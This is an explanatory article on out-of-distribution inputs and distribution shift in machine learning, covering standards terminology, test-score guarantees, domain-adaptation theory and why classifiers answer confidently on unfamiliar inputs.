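# Out-of-distribution data and AI errors: how missing or underrepresented features in training data make models unreliable

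## What an out-of-distribution input is

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To make a program that recognises road signs, a developer collects photographs of signs, labels each with the sign's name, and runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers on those photographs mostly match the labels. The program usually works well on new photographs that resemble the collection. On other kinds of photographs, such as those of another country's signs or of familiar signs under snow, it may work well or badly, and it will normally produce an answer either way. These other kinds of input are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

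People often blame an AI error on an unfamiliar input. This explanation is hard to check, partly because "unfamiliar" is vague. It can mean that the input was unlike the training data, that it fell outside the uses the developers intended, or only that it was new. Researchers, standards committees and safety engineers have used the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for all three, and the difference matters when someone asks whether a gap in the training data caused a particular failure.

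### Examples, features and distributions

The photographs with their names are the training data, and the program with its adjusted numbers is the model. A feature is a property of the input that bears on the correct output: the red rim of a speed-limit sign, or the digits inside it. The tree behind the sign is in the photograph as well, but the right answer stays the same with or without the tree, so it is no feature in this sense. (Researchers also use the word for a model's internal representation of such a property. "Learned feature" is the clearer name for that.)

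A probability distribution gives the probability of every possible outcome. For a die, this is a list of six numbers. For road signs, the outcomes could be the pictures one might get by stopping a car at a random moment somewhere in Germany and photographing the nearest sign. A speed limit sign in daylight is a likely picture, while a level-crossing sign lying in a ditch would hardly ever appear. This distribution is an idealisation, and nobody can write it down in full. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples are assumed to be a finite sample. In practice, collections of photographs rarely come from a process as simple as random stops.

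Most machine learning theory, and much everyday practice, assumes that the data for training, testing and operation are independent and identically distributed. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the "closed-world assumption". "Identically distributed" means that every example, including those the system will meet after release, comes from the same distribution. "Independent" means that one example carries no information about which example comes next. A thousand successive video frames of one stop sign are not independent, and they amount to much closer to one example than to a thousand.

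If photographs taken after a model's release come from the same distribution as its training data, they will be new to the model but similar in kind to those it was trained on. Correct output on such inputs is called in-distribution generalisation, and it is what people usually mean when they say a model has learned something rather than just memorised it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the training distribution would never or very rarely produce.

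That definition has to apply to kinds of input. If it applied to exact inputs, every photograph would be OOD, because no exact arrangement of pixels ever comes up twice. Somebody therefore has to decide how to sort inputs into kinds. A stop sign at dusk belongs to a common kind if the description is "stop sign", but perhaps to an uncommon one if the description is "stop sign, low sun behind it, lens flare across the lettering". There is also no agreed threshold for "very rarely", so OOD is a matter of degree, and two careful people can disagree about a borderline input without either being wrong about the data.

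### How a distribution can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data met in use. Write *x* for the input and *y* for the correct output. The joint distribution p(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of meeting a particular input together with a particular correct output, and it splits into factors in two ways:

p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) · p(*y* | *x*) = p(*y*) · p(*x* | *y*)

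Here p(*x*) is how often each input occurs, and p(*y* | *x*) is how likely each output is to be correct for a given input. In the other factorisation, p(*y*) is how often each correct output occurs, and p(*x* | *y*) is how the inputs that share a correct output are distributed. Hodge and colleagues define the usual types of shift as a change in one factor while the other factor in the same factorisation stays fixed.

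In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), changes, while the relation between input and correct output, p(*y* | *x*), stays the same. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A stop sign still means the same thing in the dark, but the brightness and contrast of the images are very different from those in the training data. The causes they list are mundane: a camera blurs, a loose mounting vibrates, a software module reads Fahrenheit as Celsius, fog is thicker than anyone planned for, or someone imports a car built for American roads into Britain.

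Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, p(*y*), while the examples of each answer look the same as before. Suppose a sign recogniser moves from motorways to a residential district. Signs for 30 km/h become far more common but look the same as in the training photographs. The York review illustrates label shift with the extreme case, in which a new class appears that previously had zero probability.

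In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct answers for some of them change. Suppose a transport ministry gives an existing sign a new meaning. The same pictures arrive in the same proportions as before, but the model is now wrong about some of them. None of those pictures is OOD, so a monitor that compares incoming photographs with the training photographs would not detect the change. This is one limit of OOD detection, which flags an input as unlike the training data before anyone relies on the output.

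The transport ministry's case shows why we need to distinguish "distribution shift" from "OOD input". A shift is a property of a whole stream of data, while being OOD is a property of one input. A stream can shift without containing any strange inputs, as when the mix of ordinary signs changes. A strange input can also appear without any shift, because a distribution that produces something once in ten million draws will still produce it occasionally. In practice, types of shift also occur together. Hodge and colleagues mention an autonomous car that has to take a tunnel under a river because the bridge on its route is closed, which may change both what the sensors pick up and the right response.

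### The vocabulary of the standards

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), better known as 22989, is a free international standard that establishes terminology for other AI standards. A corrected version followed in December 2025, and the Slovenian standards institute has since adopted it as SIST's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2026). Its introduction cautions that words such as "knowledge" and "learning", which appear throughout, are not meant to liken AI systems to people. When an engineer says that a model lacks knowledge of snow-covered signs, she means that training did not adjust the model's parameters to produce correct outputs for them.

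The standard defines "model" very broadly. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a national edition of an ISO/IEC technical report, adds the word "AI" to the term but repeats the definition, as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, process or data". A map would fit this definition, and so would the sign recogniser, which represents how pictures relate to names. Training data also has its own entry, number 3.3.16.

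Robustness is the entry closest to the present subject. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee responsible for these standards, quotes the definition as the "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No system can do this under literally any circumstances. An image recogniser, for example, will not maintain its performance with a cloth over the lens. The definition is usable only once someone has specified the circumstances, and the later standards on robustness are largely about how to do that.

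The standard lists eighteen terms under trustworthiness, including robustness, but "out-of-distribution" is not one of them. A draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), would add seventeen entries, from "foundation model" to "prompt", but OOD is not among these either. Voting on the draft closed in November 2025. The only new entry that helps explain OOD is "probability distribution", defined as a function that relates all possible outcomes of an observation to the probability of their occurring.

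The parts are enough to build a definition with. The following is a construction from the vocabulary's terms, and no standards body has adopted it:

> *out-of-distribution input*: input to an AI model that the probability distribution behind the model's training data would produce never or very rarely

This definition from the standards matches how the term is used in machine learning. Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends only on how it compares with the training data, not on what the makers intended or when the input was recorded.

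### A speech recogniser for German

The same committee takes a different approach in its work on testing. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025) is a Draft International Standard dated 8 December 2025, and it carries the usual warning that its text may change. It adopts the 22989 terms and lists "OOD" as an abbreviation but doesn't define it. The meaning has to be inferred from a later clause on "OOD robustness", which uses the intended domain as the reference point. This is the range of inputs and conditions that the makers designed the system to handle, whether or not the training data covers them.

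The draft's example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Distant background voices, hiss from a cheap microphone and corrupted audio files are matters of in-domain robustness, because anyone using the product as intended can encounter them. Loanwords are also in-domain. An English technical term that has become fully part of German is atypical among German words, and the recogniser may well get it wrong, but German speakers in Germany will say it. Even very rare inputs count as in-domain if they fall within the product's intended use.

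Austrian German, which has its own words and pronunciations, is outside the domain the recogniser was designed for. The committee notes that testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers does not make it a product for Austria. Users can learn from the test what to expect if they use it there anyway. An assessor can add only Austrian speakers, add Swiss speakers too, or include every German-speaking community, as long as the documentation states which other domains the test covers.

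The assessor runs the same performance test on data from the intended domain and on data from outside it, then takes the difference between the results. Suppose the recogniser gets 8% of words wrong on speakers from Germany and 14% on speakers from Austria, a drop in performance of six percentage points. If the assessor set a limit of five points before the test, the system fails on robustness to Austrian German. Under the draft, the assessor chooses the limit and has to justify it from the task and its context.

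The ISO/IEC draft also treats a change in the mix of ordinary inputs as a matter of OOD robustness, since it extends the notion to "conditions where the data is distributed differently". Suppose the intended domain has equal numbers of male and female speakers, but in practice 80% of the speakers are men. Each recording is ordinary, but if the recogniser is better with one sex than the other, its average performance will change. In the terms of the previous section, this is a covariate shift with no OOD inputs. A reader who sees "the system's OOD robustness is poor" in a conformity report therefore cannot tell whether the system failed on strange inputs or received a different mix of familiar ones.

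The draft also doesn't compare inputs with the same distribution throughout. It separately defines "distribution-shift robustness" as the ability to generalise to data from a distribution other than that of the training data, and somewhat oddly places this definition in a subclause on in-domain assessment. For OOD detection, it refers to inputs that lie completely outside the distribution of the system's input data. The comment period is a chance to resolve these inconsistencies. Until then, it is safest to check what the comparison is with wherever the draft uses "OOD".

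The American standards agency NIST defines out-of-distribution (OOD) data by its origin. Its glossary entry, taken from a 2025 NIST report, applies the term to data "collected at a different time and possibly under different conditions" from the training data, or in a different environment. This is practical because the date and place of a recording are usually on file, whereas the training distribution is not. But the word "possibly" leaves a difference in time as the only firm requirement, so on a strict reading everything a released system processes is OOD, including ordinary sentences from ordinary speakers. NIST probably does not mean this. The entry is more useful as a warning about where to look for trouble than as a test for a single input.

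The definitions come apart on quite ordinary cases. Suppose that all the recogniser's training recordings came from one campaign in 2024.

| Input | Unlike the training data? | Outside the intended domain? | Collected at another time or under other conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sentence, speaker from Germany, recorded in 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| Very rare loanword, recorded during the 2024 campaign and kept out of training | Yes | No | No |
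| Austrian German recorded in 2026, with no Austrians in the campaign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Austrian German recorded in 2026, with many Austrians in the campaign by accident | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the Austrian recording that had no counterpart in the campaign has the same answer in every column. The column about training data is the relevant one for deciding whether gaps in that data cause errors. Such a gap could explain an error on the rare loanword, even though the word is within the intended domain. If the campaign included many Austrians, an error on Austrian speech needs some other explanation, even though the product was never meant for Austria.

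### Inside the intended domain, outside the training data

Hodge and colleagues draw a map that includes cases like the loanword. Its largest region is the world, meaning all the data that a system could possibly encounter. Inside that is the operational design domain, a vehicle engineering term for the conditions under which the makers commit to showing that the system is safe. For a car, these include roads, weather and light. The operational design domain corresponds to the intended domain. Within it is a smaller region that the model adequately covers, except for some holes.

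The review places three problematic traffic signs on the map. An ordinary sign, with plenty of photographs in the training data, would lie in the covered region and cause no difficulty. A Chinese sign lies outside the design domain of a car developed for the European market. A rare European sign is inside the design domain, since the car may meet it on any trip, but it falls in the uncovered margin because it appears in only a few training images and the model may not have learned it. The holes contain signs that the model failed to learn because of how it was built. In the review's example, a developer chooses the training settings that give the highest overall score and ends up with a model that has missed one particular sign.

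The Chinese sign poses the fewest legal and commercial difficulties of the three, because the makers never promised that the car would handle it. They did promise that it would handle the rare European sign, but the training data does not support that promise. Safety engineers worry about the uncovered margin because the car is within its approved conditions there, yet the model has almost no relevant training data. At the highest level of driving automation, a car is supposed to drive anywhere, so its design domain covers the whole world. Nothing is then outside the intended domain, but the margin and the holes remain.

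Hodge and colleagues call both the margin and the holes OOD with respect to the model. This is reasonable for their purpose of catching dangerous inputs whatever the cause, but it is too broad for tracing causes. If a sign appears often enough in the training data and the model still gets it wrong, the sign is in-distribution by the definition above. The fault then lies in the training procedure or the model's design, so adding more photographs might not help.

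When a car misreads a sign, the error alone doesn't show whether the training data had too few photographs of such signs or the training went wrong. To find out, someone has to count the photographs, or add more and train again. An error on an unusual-looking input is therefore weak evidence of a gap in the data, and the less is known about the training data, the weaker that evidence is.

### Missing and underrepresented features

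A feature is missing from the training data if no training example contains it. It is underrepresented if it appears much less often in training than after deployment, or too rarely for the model to learn it.

Both definitions also apply to combinations of features, and most hidden problems involve combinations. A collection may contain thousands of stop signs and thousands of snowy scenes but no snow-covered stop sign. Someone who checks for each feature separately will find both and miss the gap. The number of combinations grows so fast with the number of features that every collection lacks most of them. Thirty properties that are each either present or absent already give about a billion combinations (2³⁰). Whether a missing combination does any harm depends on whether the model can combine what it learned about each feature separately, which neither definition determines.

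A feature can be missing from the training data because the training distribution gives it a probability of zero or close to it, or because the sample missed it by chance. The first can happen when developers exclude the feature without noticing, for example by taking all their photographs by day. Collecting ten times as many daytime photographs won't supply it. The second can happen when a feature is rare. If a sign appears in one photograph out of 10,000 on average, and the developers draw 10,000 photographs independently, the chance that none of them shows the sign is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. A larger sample from the same distribution will probably include it.

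Developers commonly split one collection of data in two, train the network on the first part, and test it on the rest. According to ISO/IEC's robustness draft, the test part can contain features that the training part lacks, so the network has no chance to learn them. The test at least reveals that gap. It can't reveal that a feature is missing from the whole collection, because neither part contains it.

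Underrepresentation is harder to establish than absence because it involves comparing the training data with the data in use or with what the model needs, and the two comparisons can give different results. A feature that appears in 1% of ten million training examples and in 20% of cases in use is badly underrepresented by proportion, yet there are 100,000 examples of it, which may be plenty. A feature that makes up 10% of both the training data and the data in use is proportionally represented, but if the training set has only fifty examples, the model has five to learn from. How many examples are "too few" depends on the model and the training method as well as on the feature. The rare European sign on the York map might be learnable from twenty photographs by one method and not by another, so the line between the uncovered margin and the holes is less sharp in practice than in theory.

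Adding data does not necessarily make a model more reliable on an underrepresented feature. The technical report on functional safety adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards warns in its introduction that as a model takes in more instances of what people already know about, these gain weight and steer it away from behaviour that is less frequent but still real. Continued training can therefore improve average performance while leaving performance on rare, dangerous cases unchanged or worse. The introduction also says that if the training data misses important cases, the resulting models are incorrect. This is sound engineering caution but too strong as a statement of fact, because a model that has seen stop signs and has seen snow may correctly identify a snow-covered stop sign the first time it encounters one.

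## What a good test score guarantees, and where the guarantee ends

Before releasing a model, developers normally measure its accuracy on a test set held out from training. If a sign recogniser correctly identifies the signs in 97% of 10,000 held-out photographs, they expect it to do about as well on later photographs. A short proof supports this expectation and shows what must be true of the later photographs for it to hold.

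### The proof for a fixed model

Let *p* be the model's true accuracy, the probability that it is right about a random input from the distribution the test set was drawn from. Nobody can observe *p*, so developers estimate it with the score on *n* test items. Let *X*ᵢ be 1 if the model is right about item *i* and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average p̂ = (*X*₁ + … + *X*ₙ)/*n*, and the question is how far p̂ can differ from *p* by chance.

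Take the chance that the score is too high by ε or more. For any positive number *t*,

P(p̂ − *p* ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−*tn*ε) · E[exp(*t*(*X*₁ − *p*) + … + *t*(*X*ₙ − *p*))]

where E stands for the average over all the test sets that could have come up. This is an application of Markov's inequality, and the idea behind it is simple. If the average wealth in a town is 1,000 euros and nobody is in debt, at most a tenth of the people can have 10,000 euros or more.

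The exponential of a sum is a product. Because the test items are independent, the average of that product equals the product of the averages, which leaves *n* factors of the form E[exp(*t*(*X*ᵢ − *p*))]. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(*t*²/8), whatever *p* is. The bound is therefore exp(−*tn*ε + *nt*²/8). It is smallest at *t* = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2*n*ε²). The same argument works for a score that is too low, and adding the two chances gives Hoeffding's inequality:

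P(|p̂ − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2*n*)). For *n* = 10,000 this is 0.0136, so measured accuracy lies within about 1.4 percentage points of true accuracy with at least 95% probability. This margin is wide because the inequality has to hold for every possible *p*. For a model that is right about 97% of the time, the normal approximation gives a margin of 0.3 points.

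The proof assumes the model was fixed before anyone looked at the test items. If developers try 100 versions on the same photographs and keep the best one, any of the 100 could have scored well by luck, so the margin at the same confidence widens to about 2.0 points.

By definition, *p* is the model's accuracy on the distribution behind the test set. The proof doesn't involve later inputs, so reading *p* as the accuracy in use requires the further assumption that those inputs come from the same distribution. If they come from another one, the proof is still correct, but the accuracy in use may differ from *p*.

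In their survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) give the standard guarantee that, with enough examples and no shift, average error on the sample converges to true error. They add that a model trained in the ordinary way "will perform poorly" when the distributions differ, but this doesn't follow. A shift removes the guarantee, but accuracy may rise, fall or stay the same. For example, a recogniser trained in all weathers may well do better than its test score in a place where it is always sunny.

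### Rare cases inside an average

Suppose the recogniser is right about 98% of common signs and 40% of rare ones. If 99 photographs in 100 show common signs, its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 40% = 97.4%. In a district where half the signs are of the rare kind, its accuracy is 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 40% = 69%. The model and its accuracy within each group are unchanged, so its worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is 40% in both cases.

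This was hard to detect from the overall test score. If the model had been equally good on both groups, it would have scored about 98%, only 0.6 points more, which is less than Hoeffding's margin of 1.4 points for 10,000 items. Scoring the rare signs separately helps, but 10,000 random photographs include only about 100 of them. With *n* = 100 the margin is 13.6 points, so a measured accuracy of 40% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 26% to 54%. To reduce that margin to 1.4 points, the developers need 10,000 rare signs. They would have to photograph about a million signs at random or search for rare ones deliberately.

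Once developers know the accuracy in each group, they can calculate the overall accuracy for any mix of those groups. This works only for groups that somebody thought to separate and that appear in the test. Rare features may not appear. A sign that turns up in one photograph in 10,000 is absent from a random sample of 10,000 about 37% of the time, and developers need about 30,000 photographs for a 95% chance of including it at least once. If they take one sample of 10,000 for training and another for testing, there is about a 14% chance that both miss the sign. There is a 23% chance that it is missing from training but present in the test, and then a single wrong answer typically lowers the score by one hundredth of a percentage point.

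One rare feature missing from the training data hardly affects overall accuracy, but there may be many such features. If 1,000 different features each appear independently in one photograph in 10,000, a training set of 10,000 photographs will lack about 370 of them, and about 3.6% of later photographs will contain at least one of those missing features. This happens without any distribution shift, and the test score already reflects the errors on such photographs, on average. Missing features can therefore cause errors even when the guarantee holds in full.

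### Two models with the same score

Suppose the developers took all their photographs in clear weather. One model recognises stop signs by the eight-sided outline, and another by the letters STOP. Every stop sign in the collection has both features and no other sign has either, so the two models agree on every training and test photograph. When snow covers the letters but leaves the outline visible, only the model that uses the outline is still right. More clear-weather photographs would not have shown the difference between the models, because they agree on those as well.

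The same construction works for any task. Changing a model's answers only on inputs that the training distribution never produces gives a second model that fits the data exactly as well as the original. Which of the two a learning method produces therefore depends on its inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that determine its output where it has no examples. A nearest-neighbour method gives a new input the label of the most similar training examples, so its inductive bias is that similar inputs have the same label. A neural network's inductive bias comes from its architecture and training procedure, and is much harder to write down.

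In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) looked for underspecification in working systems, which they define as a training pipeline's ability to return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices during training. The models' accuracy was 75.9% ± 0.11 on the ordinary test set but varied far more on artificially corrupted photographs.

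All 50 models had practically the same training data, architecture and ordinary test score, so the random seed is the only candidate explanation for the spread in their performance on inputs unlike the training photographs. The test score did not show which models would do well on those inputs. The same paper reports a similar problem with retinal images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

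Another of its examples is an epidemic model that doesn't use a neural network. The model divides a population into people who can still catch a disease, people who have it and people who have recovered. Its two adjustable numbers are β, the rate at which one infected person infects others at the start, and *D*, the average length of the illness in days. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine this difference but barely constrain β or *D* separately.

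Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.1 a day. A model with a 5-day illness and β = 0.3 fits that growth, and so does a model with a 20-day illness and β = 0.15. Both would pass a test on held-out case counts from the early weeks, but the first predicts that about 6% of the population will be ill at the peak, and the second predicts about 30%. To predict the height of the peak, a forecaster needs to know how long people stay ill, which is medical knowledge from outside the case counts.

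### A bound for data from elsewhere

Some guarantee may survive if the new data is not too different from the old. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much, for tasks with two possible answers. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the mail of one group of users and then goes to a new user. The setting that supplies the labelled training data is the source, and the setting of use is the target. Let *H* be the class of models that the training method can choose from. Then for every model *h* in *H*:

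target error(*h*) ≤ source error(*h*) + ½ *d*(source, target) + λ

Source error is the ordinary error rate, which a held-out test measures with the precision calculated above.

The divergence *d* compares the inputs of the two settings and ignores the correct answers. Any two models from *H* disagree with each other at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair can produce. If the outline model and the lettering model disagree on no clear-weather photographs but on 30% of those from a snowy week, then ½*d* is at least 0.3. An advantage of this measure is that it ignores changes to which no model in *H* is sensitive. One can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, since the divergence is smaller when the classifier does worse.

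λ is the error of the best joint model. Of all the models in *H*, take the one whose error on the source plus error on the target is lowest, and call that lowest sum λ. A large λ means that no model in the class does well in both settings, so training on the source alone is hopeless. The transport ministry's new meaning for an existing sign is a case of this. The divergence is zero, but if the sign appears in 10% of photographs, any model must be wrong about it either under the old meaning or under the new one, so λ is at least 0.1.

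The proof mostly consists of counting disagreements. Let *h*\* be the best joint model. Wherever *h* is wrong about a target input, either *h*\* is also wrong or the two models disagree, so the target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h*\* plus the rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds the rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½*d*. On the source, the models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of *h* is therefore at most its source error plus ½*d* plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of *h*\*.

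Nobody can measure λ from unlabelled data, because it includes an error rate on the target, and counting errors requires correct answers for target inputs. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that this term usually requires some labelled target data, and that reducing the divergence to zero might still not be enough. A developer who has no labelled target data therefore has to assume that λ is small. One who has plenty hardly needs the bound, because they can measure the target error directly and use Hoeffding's inequality for the margin.

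The bound is also loose for large models. Estimating the divergence from samples adds a term that grows with the VC dimension of *H*, the largest number of inputs that the models in *H* can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 10 and a million unlabelled inputs from each setting, this term is about 0.07 at 95% confidence. With a VC dimension of a million and ten million inputs from each setting, it is above 7, and since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound rules nothing out. The same is true for networks with many millions of adjustable parameters, so for them the theorem is useful only as a list of what can go wrong.

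### Why a cleverer method does not remove the problem

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no training method can do without any of these conditions. This holds even if the method has any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and even under covariate shift, meaning that the correct answer for a given input is the same in both settings.

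The central construction is a row of closely spaced points on a line. The source is the odd-numbered points, where the correct answer is always "no", and the target is the even-numbered points. Simple models that divide the line at a single cut-off can barely separate the two sets, so the divergence is close to zero. Covariate shift also holds, because the sets share no points and so no point can have two different answers. Yet the correct answer on the even points could be "no" throughout or "yes" throughout, and the available data would be the same in both cases. For any model the method returns, the error rates on the target in these two cases add up to 100%. So for every method and every sample size, there is a target on which the model has at least a 50% chance of being wrong at least half the time.

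Covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough to guarantee that a good test score carries over to new data. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing. Covariate shift is less harmless than it looks because nearly any pattern of correct answers is consistent with it when exact inputs almost never repeat. A stop sign means the same thing under snow, but that only helps a model whose inductive bias makes it treat the snowy sign like the clean one.

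A popular remedy is to re-weight the training data, giving more weight to examples that resemble the new inputs. This can work very well, but it can also make the model much worse. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "yes" up to 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "yes" again above 0.9. The available models all answer "yes" below some cut-off and "no" above it. The best cut-off for the training data is 0.7, with an error rate of 10%. If the new inputs all lie above 0.9, an ordinary model answers "no" to them, and a model trained on re-weighted data answers "yes". Re-weighting therefore reduces the error rate on the new inputs from 100% to zero if the correct answer there is still "yes", but raises it from zero to 100% if the correct answer has changed to "no". The labelled examples and the unlabelled new inputs are the same in both cases, so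 the developer cannot tell from them whether to re-weight.

These examples are contrived. Correct answers rarely alternate from one point to the next in practice, and the paper acknowledges that learning does carry over to new settings in animals, people and machines. The theorems show that a guarantee requires either labelled examples from the target or some further assumption about how the two settings are related. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that even under some very strong assumptions, the required number of examples grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. It also identifies settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually much cheaper than labelled ones.

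### When rare features combine

Under some assumptions, a model can handle combinations of features that were absent from its training data. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) analyses a case in which each feature contributes separately to the output. This is like working out prices from shopping receipts that list only the items and the total. Bread and milk are on hundreds of receipts, enough to work out that together they cost 3 euros. Saffron is on one receipt, with bread and milk, for a total of 12 euros, so saffron costs 9. Another receipt shows in the same way that a truffle costs 30. The total for a basket of saffron and a truffle is then easy to predict, even though nobody has ever bought them together.

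The formal assumptions are strict. Each feature appears independently of the others, with a probability that falls as a power law from the common features to the rare ones. Each example contains only a few features, and the correct output is a weighted sum of them. There are many more features than training examples. Of all the weights that fit the training data best, the training method returns those with the smallest sum of squares.

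Under these assumptions, most examples contain either no rare feature or exactly one. The examples without rare features determine the weights of the common features. Subtracting the common features' contribution from the label of an example with one rare feature leaves that feature's weight. If the labels contain no noise, the model recovers the exact weights of almost all the features that occur in training, including many that occur only once, and its error on new combinations of them has the same small bound as its error on ordinary data. If the labels contain noise with variance σ², a combination of *t* rare features that each occurred once adds a squared error of about σ²*t*, up to a logarithmic factor. The model has to memorise the examples containing these one-off features, because each is the only evidence about its rare feature's weight.

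The result distinguishes missing combinations of features from missing features. A feature that no training example contains gets a weight of zero, as if the item were free. Features that appear only together are an intermediate case. If saffron and truffles had appeared only once, on the same receipt, the data would determine only their combined price, 39 euros. The method would choose the smallest weights that fit, pricing each at 19.50 euros. The total would then be right for a basket with both but wrong by 10.50 euros for a basket with only one.

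Zhou and colleagues then tried small neural networks on a similar task. Each input was three images of handwritten digits, and the network had to predict their sum. Among the 32,000 training inputs, the digit 0 appeared 77,435 times and the digit 8 only 955 times. The researchers varied the number of 9s, the rarest digit, and tested the networks on inputs that always contained a 9, mostly in combinations absent from training. Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results did well, while a network that took in the three images as a single stack did much worse.

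In a harder version, ten characters from other alphabets each appeared exactly once in training, and each test input contained two of them. All four networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. The three that processed images separately had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18, where loss measures the distance between predicted and true sums. The stacked network had a test loss of 23. All four had the same gaps in their training data, so the difference comes from their architecture. When the researchers trained the networks with strong weight decay, which keeps weights small and here discouraged memorisation, test losses for the three successful networks rose to between 0.64 and 2.87.

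This is good evidence that a missing combination need not cause an error, but the conditions were favourable. The networks that succeeded were built with the right way of splitting up the problem. The test with the foreign characters reused the training images, so it tested whether networks could recombine those images, not whether they could recognise the characters in another person's handwriting. Real features often occur together, as snow and poor light do, and they interfere with one another. Snow on a stop sign, for example, hides part of the sign. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only linear models, and that memorising can do harm when a rare feature happens to coincide with another feature or with a wrong label.

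### How often inputs fall outside

Each of these results depends on a condition: that later inputs come from the training distribution, that λ is small, or that features add up. No theorem can determine how often a car in Hamburg will encounter a sign with no counterpart in its training data, because that depends on the city and on which photographs were collected. Measuring it requires gathering inputs from actual use and checking them.

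The arithmetic for such a check is the same as for rare features. If 10,000 inputs sampled at random from real use include no OOD inputs, we can be 95% confident that the true OOD rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A fleet of cars that photographs a million signs a day could still meet up to about 300 OOD signs daily. The estimate also goes out of date when the roads, cameras or weather change, because it too assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the sample.

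## What a network computes on an input it has no knowledge of

Suppose one of those 300 signs warns drivers of migrating toads. It is a white triangle with a red rim and a black toad in the middle. The recogniser can name forty signs, including a similar one for deer, but no photograph in its training data showed a toad. It puts the new photograph through the same arithmetic as every other photograph and outputs the name of one of the forty signs.

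### A forced choice

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds offsets called biases, and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the results. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. The first layer receives the pixels. The last layer before the output produces a list of numbers, often several hundred, each measuring how strongly one learned feature appears in the picture. Because training adjusted these features to tell forty signs apart, some may respond to triangles or red rims and others to the shapes inside the sign.

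None of the features responds specifically to toads. The toad's outline may leave the shape features close to zero, so that it has little effect on the rest of the calculation. It may also partly match a feature that normally responds to the deer, since both are dark shapes with legs. The resulting numbers are then similar to those for a faint deer in a triangle.

Which of these happens depends on the features the network learned in training. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained image networks of five designs under many settings and measured how useful their features were for telling apart classes that were absent from training. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on the familiar classes differed markedly on the new ones. Those whose features varied in fewer directions within each familiar class tended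 to do worse on the new classes. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a network can specialise so narrowly in its training classes that its features are of little use for anything else.

The output layer has one weight for each pair of a feature and a sign. For each sign, it multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the products and an offset, which gives a score *s*. A function called softmax then turns the forty scores into confidences:

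confidence in sign *k* = exp(*s*ₖ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*₄₀))

The confidences are all positive and add up to 1. Suppose the toad photograph scores 3 for "deer" and 1 for "general danger", and the other signs score too low to matter. The confidence in "deer" is then 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. If all forty scores were five points lower, the confidence would still be 0.88, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Low scores for every sign would hint that none of them fits, but softmax discards this information.

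No step in this calculation has an output that means "the training data contained nothing like this". Developers can reject answers below a minimum confidence, but the answer for the toad sign would pass most such limits. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that a minimum confidence helps somewhat but doesn't solve the problem of "fooling images", which are unrecognisable to people but still get a confident label. Developers can also add a forty-first class for "none of these", but they then need examples of it, and those may not include toads.

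Sometimes the features do respond unusually to an unfamiliar input, but the output layer loses this evidence. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) traces the loss to small weights. A feature that is useful for recognising one class is usually irrelevant to another, so training gives it a weight near zero for that other class, whose score then barely changes however strongly the feature responds. For one ImageNet class, the researchers compared 40 pictures of the class with pictures of unknown things that the network had assigned to it. The two groups had visibly different features, but their average scores were similar, at 8.959 for the class and 8.143 for the unknown things. The researchers had picked the unknown pictures with the highest confidence, so the scores may not usually be this close.

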